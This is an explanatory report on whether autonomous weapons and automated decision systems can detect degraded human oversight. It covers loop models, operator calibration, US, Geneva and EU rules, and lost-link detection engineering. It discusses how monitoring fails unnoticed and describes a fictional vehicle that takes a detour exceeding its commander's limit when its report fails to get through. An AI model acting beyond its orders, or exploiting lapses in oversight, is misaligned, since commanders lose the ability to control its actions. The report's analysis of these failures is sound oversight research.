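# Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Systems: Can the System Detect That Oversight Has Degraded?

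## How a person is kept in the decision loop, and how oversight degrades

Human oversight of an automated system means that people monitor what the system does, check its outputs, and step in or overrule it when they must. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines it similarly. Oversight gets most attention where the system is a weapon. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that its user may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where. States have argued over such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument on them, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Armed forces promise that a person supervises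 the machine, and banks and hospitals that let software sort payments or patients promise much the same.

Suppose a weapon's camera picks up a vehicle, the software labels it a military truck, and the picture goes to an operator. A few seconds later the weapon receives the message "approved". Its software can check that the message arrived whole, that it carries a valid key, which console it came from and how long the answer took. The message doesn't show whether the operator looked at the picture, or would have refused if the picture had shown a school bus.

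### From detection to strike

Soldiers call the sequence that ends in a strike the kill chain. Sensors detect an object, software or a person identifies it, and the system tracks it so that the aim holds while it moves. The next step is selection, the decision to attack this object and not another, and then the weapon engages. A person can limit the area, time and kinds of target before launch, approve or refuse the target at selection, and watch the attack and call it off. Descriptions of real weapons often leave unclear who decides to fire. For example, JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that Bullfrog, a system the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, automatically detects and tracks drones and aims a firearm at them, but that account doesn't establish who decides to fire.

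People usually describe human involvement in decisions in terms of a "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the loop terms to the Pentagon's weapon categories, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives examples of weapons in each category.

- **Human in the loop:** the system applies force, or carries out its decision, only after a person approves that action. With earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target), an operator did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive.
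- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones this way. They can run the whole mission, and the operator supervises.
- **Human out of the loop:** after activation, nobody needs to intervene again. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, arguably belongs here.

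A weapon's class depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. Anduril sells its Altius drone as "on the loop," but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call when the drone finds a possible target, which would put a person in the loop. Just Security concludes that the choice to let a weapon act alone matters as much as its ability to do so. The only difference between the two modes may be a standing order, or perhaps a software setting.

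Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the loop metaphor hides more than it explains. They ask designers a plainer question, whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction. This question is better for detecting failed oversight because the answer determines what happens when the operator is silent. If the operator faints, a machine that needs an instruction will not strike, while one that acts unless halted will carry out every strike.

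An approval can also remain valid after the situation that the commander judged no longer exists. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. US definitions let an operator select a "specific target group" as well as a single target, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the group.

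### The same structure in a bank or a ward

Fraud screening at a bank has these parts too. Software scores each card payment and flags the suspicious ones. The bank can hold a flagged payment until an analyst decides whether to allow it, which puts the analyst in the loop. Alternatively, it can let the software block payments by itself while the analyst watches the queue and releases any blocked by mistake. A hospital faces the same choice with an alarm that predicts sepsis. It can have a nurse confirm each alert before anything happens, or let the alert start a protocol that the nurse can cancel.

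*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a position "over the loop", where people set the objectives and review only aggregate performance, and describes the drawbacks of each arrangement. Case-by-case approval is the strongest and slowest form of oversight, and it decays into rubber-stamping when volume rises. Supervision from on the loop depends on vigilance, which fades. Review from over the loop can handle large numbers of decisions but catches harm to an individual late. Human approval must also affect the outcome. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) give the example of a physician who disputes a diagnostic program's conclusion. The program must offer a way to change the result, and the changed result must then take effect.

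Wilson and colleagues object that decision systems of this kind contain no real loop. In a robot, sensors send information to the controller, which sends commands back to the motors, but in a decision system the outcome does not routinely return to the people and sources that fed it. This matters in practice because an analyst who never hears how a case turned out has little chance to correct their trust in the software.

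Nearly all the people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as today's default, and many anticipated a move to on-the-loop supervision as confidence grows. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human".

### Three ways for oversight to fail

**Loss of the link.** The link is the communication channel that carries information to the operator and commands back to the system. A system can detect a broken link directly because messages stop arriving. Many designs use a heartbeat, a message sent at regular intervals only to show that the other end is still there. After enough missed heartbeats or failed acknowledgements, the system declares the link lost and starts its fallback behaviour, such as holding, returning, shutting down or carrying on. Some forces plan for this loss. In Operation Spiderweb,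 Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the pilot's signal. A weapon may also have no link at all. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, from Homeland Security News Wire, describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian commanders inferred that it guided itself because it apparently had no antenna.

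**Absence or inattention.** The link works, but the operator is absent or distracted. This leaves much less evidence than a failed link. A heartbeat signal from the console shows only that the console has power. If the system asks the operator for responses, it can record when they are late or missing. If it doesn't, it receives the same signals from an attentive supervisor with no objections as from an unattended console.

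**Loss of operator calibration** occurs when the operator is present, awake and responding but no longer distinguishes good machine outputs from bad ones. To the system, everything looks normal because approvals still arrive on time, from the right console and in the right format. The log may even look better than before, since an operator who has stopped checking the outputs responds faster and objects less.

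### Calibration and discrimination

Operator calibration is how well the operator's reliance on the machine matches the machine's reliability in each case. If a target-recognition program is nearly always right in clear weather but often wrong in smoke, a well-calibrated operator relies on it in clear weather and checks its outputs carefully in smoke. Good calibration should lead to discrimination, meaning that the operator approves correct outputs more often than wrong ones.

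In this invented example, a machine puts forward 100 cases, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and four operators each review all of them.

| Operator | Correct outputs approved (of 80) | Wrong outputs approved (of 20) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| D | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Suppose a machine produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are correct. Operator A approves 95% of the correct outputs and 20% of the wrong ones. Operator B approves 80% of each kind. B's approval rate matches the machine's reliability, so B's trust looks perfect on average, but B's approvals are unrelated to whether a particular output is correct. A system that counts approvals records 80 for each operator. To tell the operators apart, it would have to identify the 20 wrong outputs, and if the machine could do that, it would not have proposed them.

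Operator C trusts the machine too much. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe over-trust as overconfidence in a machine's capabilities, which may keep operators from noticing its errors and malfunctions. Much of this over-trust comes from automation bias, the tendency to rely on the machine instead of checking for oneself. An operator with this bias may follow an automated recommendation, or assume that all is well because no alarm has sounded. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, stresses that the bias can persist despite contradictory evidence.

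Operator D trusts the machine too little. D lets no wrong output through but also rejects half of the correct ones, and Hepworth and colleagues add that under-trust often raises the operator's workload. It can also be dangerous. When a US Navy F/A-18 leaves a carrier by catapult, the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and Kahn reports that pilots must keep their hands off the stick because manual correction makes a crash more likely. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was the stronger of the two and improved it where the AI was not. So adding a reviewer to a good machine does not reliably improve decisions, and under-trust like D's may be part of the reason. Under-trust shows up as many refusals and long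 delays, although a burst of refusals could equally mean that the machine has begun to fail and the operator has noticed.

### Presence and control

A person's sign-off is easy to obtain, even when oversight has broken down. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) attributes this breakdown to the conditions in which people review decisions. They have too little time, they cannot see the underlying data, or their institution rewards speed over verification. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the best-known example, the reported twenty seconds that Israeli operators spent on each target that the Lavender system generated in Gaza. Wilson and colleagues point out that European data-protection rights on automated decisions apply only where a decision rests "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation has an incentive to add a nominal reviewer. *Reframing AI Loss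 of Control* (2026) sensibly argues that human review stops being a useful safeguard once the person treats the machine's suggestion as effectively beyond challenge, even if that person is still formally in the loop.

People who accept all this still disagree about where human judgement should sit.

One camp wants *meaningful human control* when the weapon is used. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, as Liu and Xu recount. The phrase has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that most versions share: a trained operator who gets clear information from the system, a way to intervene with enough time to understand the situation, predictable and well-tested behaviour, and a framework of accountability. This camp argues that people can see the actual target only at the moment of use, and that limits written the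 day before cannot account for a school bus that turns up there. The objections are that a person who must approve each strike becomes the slowest part of the weapon and depends on a communications link that the enemy is trying to jam.

Others treat control as a series of human judgements made over the weapon's whole life. A Just Security article, whose author also wrote a three-part series in *International Law Studies*, takes this view and rejects the picture of one person pressing one trigger. US policy is similar. According to the Congressional Research Service, it calls for human judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon but does not require manual control. The two camps overlap, since the 70-odd states that backed a binding control standard in Geneva in March 2026 also wanted it to apply from design to use.

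The life-cycle view is more realistic about fast weapons. But as autonomy rises, authority moves into design and policy, and deliberation at the point of action disappears, as Annett and Giordano (2026) point out in *Losing the Loop*. The view also works only if people keep monitoring the weapon after deployment. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the finding is still a concern for a view that relies on later stages to make up for limited deliberation when the weapon is used.

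Hepworth and colleagues propose *meaningful human command* instead. They borrow from mission command, the military practice in which a superior states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the execution to subordinates. In their fictional example, an unmanned vehicle carries a wounded soldier to surgery. It offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly concealed one and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends its report, receives a warning that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already halfway through it.

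The paper presents this as disciplined initiative, and in a medical evacuation most readers will agree. If the vehicle were armed, the same behaviour would be that of a machine that exceeded its orders because it could not reach anyone. The example also shows how little of the oversight the vehicle can detect. It could measure the detour against its limit and register the failed message, but it could not detect whether the commander had read the risks or just tapped the first acceptable route, because the order in its memory would be the same in both cases.

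## What rules and doctrine require when oversight degrades

If the US military bought an armed version of that evacuation vehicle, the vehicle would come under Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Diplomats in Geneva have drafted international rules for the same kind of weapon, and the European Union has a law on human oversight of civilian AI. These texts show what governments tell engineers to build, but they are weaker evidence of what engineers do build. Most of their provisions on failed oversight are limits that a weapon can obey without detecting that anything has gone wrong.

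### The American directive

The Department of Defense's 2012 version covered semi-autonomous weapons on drones and other unmanned platforms. These weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", they must not select and engage a target that an authorised operator has not already selected. A drone that lost contact with its pilot could therefore finish attacking the truck the pilot had chosen, but it could not select and attack another.

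A designer could obey this rule without building a link detector, because a weapon that cannot choose targets complies whether or not the link is working. A weapon needs to detect the loss of the link only if it can choose targets itself and its software must stop it from doing so when the link is down.

The Department of Defense's updated *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits the rule. It mentions "communications degradation" only in the glossary, in a list of possible causes of failure that also includes jamming, spoofing and human error. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the list repeats the one from 2012. The Pentagon therefore still recognises degraded communications as a possible cause of failure, but no longer specifies how the weapon must respond.

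The change may matter less than it seems. A semi-autonomous weapon is still one that engages only targets an operator has selected, and a weapon designed to choose its own targets in any mode loses the semi-autonomous exemption from senior review. A drone built to start choosing targets once the enemy jams it would therefore normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and approval at the same level again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. The officials may also approve the drone, since, as War on the Rocks points out, the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The article gives the prospect of fighting in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications as a reason such weapons are increasingly critical. Some planners see the loss of communications, which triggered a restriction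 in 2012, as the main argument for letting the weapon continue.

The closest thing to a general fallback rule is that a weapon must complete its engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to destroy a radar inside a ten-kilometre box within thirty minutes. If the munition finds the radar in the twenty-ninth minute and cannot reach it in time, it has to break off or get the operator's agreement to go on. At that point it becomes, in the terms Wilson and colleagues prefer, a machine that needs a positive instruction. On a plain reading of "obtain", an unanswered request is not enough, so the munition must terminate the engagement if the link is down.

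But the clause applies when the weapon fails to keep within its limits, which it can check with a clock and a position fix, whatever the operator's condition. If the operator faints in the fifth minute and the munition finds the radar in the tenth, it can strike without breaching the clause. If an inattentive operator taps "continue" by reflex, that also counts as operator input. The directive leaves commanders free to make a working link or a responsive operator one of the mission's constraints, in which case losing it would trigger the clause. Designers also cannot infer that stopping is always the right answer. Under the glossary's definition, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not "never engaging targets".

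The directive requires the services to certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement. The interface must give operators "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. No clause requires the weapon to collect information about the operator.

The gap matters most for weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The Pentagon exempts these from senior review if they engage only materiel, such as incoming missiles, and if an operator supervises them. "Operator-supervised" means that the weapon is designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. A weapon still meets this definition if its supervisor has fallen asleep at the console. The exemption therefore depends partly on the operator staying alert, but the directive does not require any check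 of the operator's alertness while the weapon is running.

One other provision, read generously, might cover a badly calibrated crew, such as one that has begun to approve everything. Before a weapon that needs senior approval is fielded, the reviewing officials must verify that a monitoring regime exists to catch changes in the environment, the data "and use" that could contribute to failures. The glossary also counts "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure. However, the duty to notice such changes falls on the organisation, not the weapon.

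A Government Accountability Office survey of ten Pentagon AI projects offers some evidence of how seriously programmes take this kind of monitoring. It measured them against a separate 2021 memo, whose six tenets include real-time monitoring. Most of the projects had at least begun to follow the tenets, which suggests that some monitoring takes place, but KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements did not align with them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the memo is not a department instruction. The division that helps to teach the guidelines had authority to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, so an engineer who wanted advice on how to detect that a crew's oversight was degrading would have had very few people to ask.

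### Whether the 2023 text still applies

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 version may still be in force in December 2026.

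The memorandum gives conflicting indications of what a new version would contain. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to ensure that AI systems are controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. As with the supervised weapons, this definition concerns an ability, which an organisation can have without using.

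Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that the 90-day deadline raised serious questions about whether the department had sufficiently analysed the risks to American troops, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. Outsiders would struggle to check the answer. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

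### The 2026 targeting doctrine

Policy sets conditions for building and fielding a weapon, while doctrine guides commanders in how to fight. US joint targeting doctrine lays out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg reporters who read it described its contents in an article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future calls today's systems "human in the loop" because a human initiates the action. It looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances may require completely autonomous systems.

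The Pentagon replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future, and "critical" is open to interpretation. But the assurance goes further than the written policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 rewrite, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 directive doesn't contain the phrase either, nor does it require a person in the loop.

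If the military does move from human initiation to human monitoring, the system will no longer need the operator to act before it strikes. A lapse in attention, which now delays a strike, would then let it proceed without the operator's check.

The doctrine says commanders must be careful to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and remain responsible for what happens in their area. An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking. The text acknowledges a need for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. These instructions are for people, and Bloomberg's account mentions no provision for what the system should do when its operator stops monitoring it. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help, for example by automatically checking proposed targets against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Such a check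 could catch some bad targets even when the operator has stopped looking for them, though a person would still have to take the flag seriously.

### The Geneva text

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. A Group of Governmental Experts had until the end of 2026 to agree by consensus on "elements of an instrument". Its chair kept a rolling text, a draft revised during negotiations. The version of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) is the most useful on degraded oversight because it contains concrete measures.

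The text has a short list of prohibitions and a longer list of things states "should" do. Under the prohibition relevant to a broken link, states may not use a LAWS if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. A commander who can limit a weapon only by radio would have trouble meeting that test against an enemy known to jam radio.

The recommended measures include limits on the types of target a weapon may engage by itself and on the duration, area and number of those engagements. These limits cap the damage whether the link has failed, the operator has left or the operator has stopped thinking, and the weapon doesn't have to detect which has happened. Another measure would keep the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, so a drone out of contact could not widen its target list.

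Under the measure on deactivation, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Self-deactivation can run on a timer, but remote deactivation needs a working link. Because of the "and/or", a state could satisfy the measure with remote deactivation alone, leaving nobody able to stop the weapon if the link is lost.

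The rolling text also calls for states to take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", which refers directly to the third kind of failure. But the provision specifies no measures and sets no standard of performance, so a training lecture would satisfy it.

The text then went through several more drafts. The meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a new rolling text on 5 June, a draft report on 7 July, further suggestions from the chair on 31 August and a revised report on 3 September. The group adopted the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026.

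The clearest change from December to September is in the definition of a LAWS. The December text defined it as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the final wording in paragraph 25, where the components need only be "operating together". The final definition also requires the system to be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December definition did not include this requirement, and a sub-paragraph specified that use without loss of life did not exclude a weapon from the definition.

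Both definitions depend on what the weapon can do. Read literally, they cover a weapon that normally waits for approval but can continue alone when its link drops. This is sensible, because such a weapon is autonomous just when nobody can supervise it. The looser phrase "operating together" raises a different problem. As EJIL: Talk! explains, in a network of sensors and weapons one node may spot the target, another confirm it and a third fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances. It is hard to assign responsibility for noticing failed oversight in such a network, because the console that detects a missing operator may be several nodes away from the launcher.

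Other changes concern safeguards. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, which relays a Washington Post report in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, the American and Russian delegations secured the removal of four things in the last stage of the talks:

- a requirement that a human verify a target selected by AI before the strike
- a requirement that systems operate "predictably"
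- a requirement that they operate "reliably"
- a provision on the ethical aspects of using AI in combat

The December text had included "due regard for ethical considerations". It did not contain the words "predictably" or "reliably", so these were presumably added in a later draft and then removed. It also had no explicit step of verifying each target. The closest provision was that a human should assess the legal obligations, with particular regard to the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

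The loss of the verification requirement matters most for oversight. It would have put a person in the loop and given designers a reason to make the weapon stop when that person was no longer there. Without the requirement, a weapon that loses its human verifier breaks no rule. Predictability matters too, because operators can hardly learn when to trust a machine whose behaviour they can't anticipate. UNN does not list the clauses on deactivation, duration and automation bias among the removals, but this is only weak evidence that they survived unchanged, because a second-hand news summary may leave out changes that a line-by-line comparison would show.

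### Binding rules or existing law

On 21 November 2026 the convention's Review Conference gave states two more years to develop an instrument, a decision Anews reported as progress. The instrument could be a treaty or something less binding, and the December text expressly leaves that choice open. The elements do not yet oblige any state to build anything.

Support for negotiations has grown. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) recorded 42 states that declared themselves ready in September 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign that wants a treaty, counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the convention. States that are ready to negotiate on the text do not necessarily agree with all of it.

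The case for binding rules is that general law specifies what result a commander must avoid but leaves each state to decide what to build into the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the new instrument to go further than the Geneva elements. ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. This would exclude a school occupied by soldiers, which is a military objective only because of how they use it, and that use can change within an hour. The proposal would therefore offer some protection even if oversight failed, because fewer judgements would depend on the operator if a weapon were allowed to attack only targets such as tanks and radars. In its comments on the July draft, the ICRC also urged states to keep the definition and the prohibitions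 intact.

States on the other side hold that existing humanitarian law is enough. Russia has long taken this position, and the United States has generally preferred national policy and voluntary commitments to a new treaty. Their argument is serious, and the rolling text itself affirms that humanitarian law governs all weapons "regardless of the technology used". A commander who launches a weapon that he cannot direct at a military target already breaks the law, whether the cause is a jammed radio or a faulty fuse. States must also review new weapons for legality before using them. A treaty that fixed technical definitions now might not fit the weapons of 2036, and it would restrain only the states that joined and complied.

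Supporters of new rules seem to have the stronger argument on degraded oversight. Existing law provides grounds for condemning a strike afterwards, but it gives engineers no instruction about what the weapon should do in the seconds after the operator stops responding. The Geneva elements don't give one either, beyond the limits and the switch, which is a problem for the supporters' case.

### Civilian oversight in the EU AI Act

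European law is more explicit about the operator's state of mind. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that triages emergency patients. The provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias.

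This makes over-reliance a matter of product design more directly than the American directive or the Geneva text does. But awareness is a modest goal. A warning beside each recommendation might satisfy the article, which doesn't require the provider to measure whether reviewers still catch wrong outputs. Stricter rules apply to remote biometric identification, where software matches, for example, a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The system's logs must identify these reviewers, but their names don't show how carefully they checked the match.

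Article 14 of the EU AI Act provides for a stop button but has no rule for a console that has lost contact with the system. The Act's article on robustness mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make a system resilient. The Act's main safeguard against an absent operator is that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

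The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so no European weapon designer has to follow Article 14 for a weapon. The Act's high-risk category includes the bank's credit-scoring software but expressly excludes software that detects financial fraud, so it does not cover one of the civilian cases either. An amending law also postponed the high-risk duties, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the amendment's entry into force in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

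The table sets these texts against the three failures. "Detection" means a duty on the system itself to recognise the failure.

| Text | Lost link | Absent or inattentive operator | Badly calibrated operator | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2012: no new targets for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. 2023: no specific rule | Training and the ability to intervene | Training; monitoring of "use" for weapons under senior review | Only of the weapon's own failure to keep within mission limits |
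| US targeting doctrine, April 2026, as Bloomberg described it | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Warning against over-reliance | Nothing reported |
| Geneva rolling text, December 2025 | Timely deactivation and/or self-deactivation; limits on duration and area | Responsible chain of command; the same limits | Unspecified measures against automation bias | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (civilian, not yet applicable) | Stop button, but no lost-link rule | People must be able to monitor the system | People must be able to stay aware of automation bias | None |

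## Engineering evidence: detecting a lost or degraded link

None of these texts explains how a weapon should recognise that it has lost its link. A civil aviation standard comes much closer. *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, covers the link between a remotely piloted aircraft and its pilot. It becomes applicable on 26 November 2026 and requires such aircraft systems to include equipment that detects a lost link. The convention behind the standard does not cover military aircraft, but a weapon has the same basic problem of having to conclude from a lack of messages that nobody can reach it.

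### From a missed heartbeat to a lost link

Many small drones use MAVLink, an open protocol for messages between a drone and its ground station. Both ends send heartbeats. On a radio link, according to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, they typically send one a second and treat the other end as disconnected after four or five missing ones. A drone that must also guard against false messages could work like this:

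1. The ground station sends a heartbeat with a counter and an authentication code, which it computes from the message and a secret key.
2. The drone repeats the computation with its own copy of the key. If the codes differ, the message has changed on the way or the sender lacks the key. If the counter is old, the message is a recording.
3. A heartbeat that passes these checks resets a timer. One that fails must leave the timer running, because otherwise false messages could make a dead link look alive.
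4. When the timer reaches its limit, the drone declares a lost link and starts its fallback behaviour.

ICAO's security requirements include all these checks, according to its progress report in ITU's *Report of the Director on the Activities of the Radiocommunication Sector* (2023).

Under the ICAO standard, an interruption to the link starts a "decision time", and the aircraft enters the lost state if the link does not recover within it. The standard does not specify the length of this period because the right length depends on the airspace. Once the aircraft is in the lost state, the pilot must take some action to restore normal control, even if the signal returns. This should stop an aircraft with a patchy link from switching back and forth between its pilot's commands and its fallback.

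### How long to wait

Suppose the link works but loses 20% of its heartbeats at random. If the drone declares a lost link after *k* misses in a row, and each heartbeat has a probability *p* of getting lost, the average time to a false alarm in seconds is

(1/*p*^*k* − 1) / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 5, this gives 3,124 / 0.8 = 3,905 seconds, or about 65 minutes. With *k* = 10, it gives about 141 days, but the drone takes five more seconds to detect a real break. At 30 metres a second, it flies about 300 metres before it reacts instead of 150. This looks like a very good trade-off, although a force with 1,000 such drones in the air would still get a false alarm about every three and a half hours.

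The formula assumes that losing one heartbeat doesn't make losing the next more likely. Real interference often comes in bursts. A hill, a banked wing or a jammer blocks the signal for several seconds, and every heartbeat sent in that time is lost. Suppose the link still loses 20% of heartbeats on average, but the chance of losing one is 5% if the previous one arrived and 80% if it didn't. The average burst then lasts five seconds.

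| Misses before the drone declares a lost link | Average time to a false alarm, random losses | Average time to a false alarm, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 minutes | 44 seconds |
| 5 | 65 minutes | 56 seconds |
| 7 | 27 hours | 90 seconds |
| 10 | 141 days | 3 minutes |

Waiting for ten misses instead of five now gains about two minutes. The drone would need to wait for 24 misses to cut false alarms to roughly one every 70 minutes. An engineer who measures only the average loss rate can't tell which column applies, and an enemy who jams the link can change the pattern of losses at any time.

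The alarms in the last column also may not be false, because nobody can send the drone a command during a ten-second burst. That hardly matters for a drone photographing a field, but for a weapon in its final dive, those ten seconds may be all the time the operator has to call off the strike. A single timeout for the whole flight is therefore a poor design for a weapon.

PX4, open-source autopilot software, uses two delays when a link is lost. The first has to be short because, as PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains, the vehicle keeps following the last manual command until the timeout. The vehicle then holds its position for a second period, intended to give the user time to notice the problem and override the fallback. Users can lengthen this second period for long flights with an intermittent link. At first, a false alarm causes only a few seconds of hovering, or of circling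 for a fixed-wing aircraft.

### Slow, partial and false links

ICAO considers a link interrupted if it is unavailable, discontinuous or too slow, or if the data it carries is unreliable. Counting heartbeats works well for detecting an unavailable link, but much less well for detecting the other three problems.

On a slow link, every heartbeat arrives, but late. If the operator sees a picture that is three seconds old, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour is already 50 metres further on. If the approval takes another three seconds to reach the weapon, the picture it was based on is six seconds old, plus the time the operator spent thinking. Time stamps can reveal this delay if the clocks agree, and the weapon can reject an approval that is too old. Russian drones over Ukraine relay signals from one aircraft to the next, and The Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'* (2026) explains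 that each relay adds delay and reduces the data rate. Such a network can route around a broken connection, so the link may survive but be too slow for the operator to steer by.

A link can also fail in one direction, or for one kind of data. Heartbeats are much smaller than video, so the drone may receive every heartbeat while its operator looks at a frozen screen. In July 2011 a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile over Afghanistan lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the crew. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* lists the aircraft as lost and presumed crashed. To catch partial failures, a system has to check each thing the operator needs separately. ICAO requires an alert to the pilot when the information needed for safe control falls below a set level, and another if the monitoring equipment fails. A weapon could go further and require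 each approval to identify the exact image that the operator's console displayed.

A false link carries messages from someone other than the operator. Authentication guards against this, but it proves only that the sender has the key. If an enemy captures an unlocked console, messages sent from it will still pass authentication.

Even a genuine heartbeat may not show that the control program is working. MAVSDK, a software library for programs that control drones, sends heartbeats automatically and, according to MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog*, continues even if the program using it has frozen. A watchdog timer can prevent this by stopping the heartbeats unless the program keeps resetting it. The documentation warns against resetting the timer from a separate routine that would keep running while everything else hangs. The watchdog is off by default, and slightly late resets can make a working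 program appear to have failed.

When the watchdog is on, a heartbeat shows that the program is running, but it gives no information about the operator unless the designers have added a device that checks for a live person.

### What the system does next

PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists the responses users can choose for a lost data link: ignore the loss, hold, return, land, switch off the motors or terminate the flight. A weapon could also finish an attack that a person has authorised, or continue to choose targets freely.

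Holding is the easiest fallback to reverse because the operator can take over again once the link recovers. But a drone that holds inside a jammed area may never recover its link, and it burns fuel and stays within range of enemy fire while it waits.

Returning home gets the drone away from the interference. It is the most common response, according to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2017), but it depends on the drone being able to determine its position and having a safe route. The same article describes a US Army RQ-7 Shadow that lost contact with its controller. A hiker found it in remote mountains about 1,000 kilometres away, and it had apparently flown until its fuel ran out. The Army was still investigating the cause.

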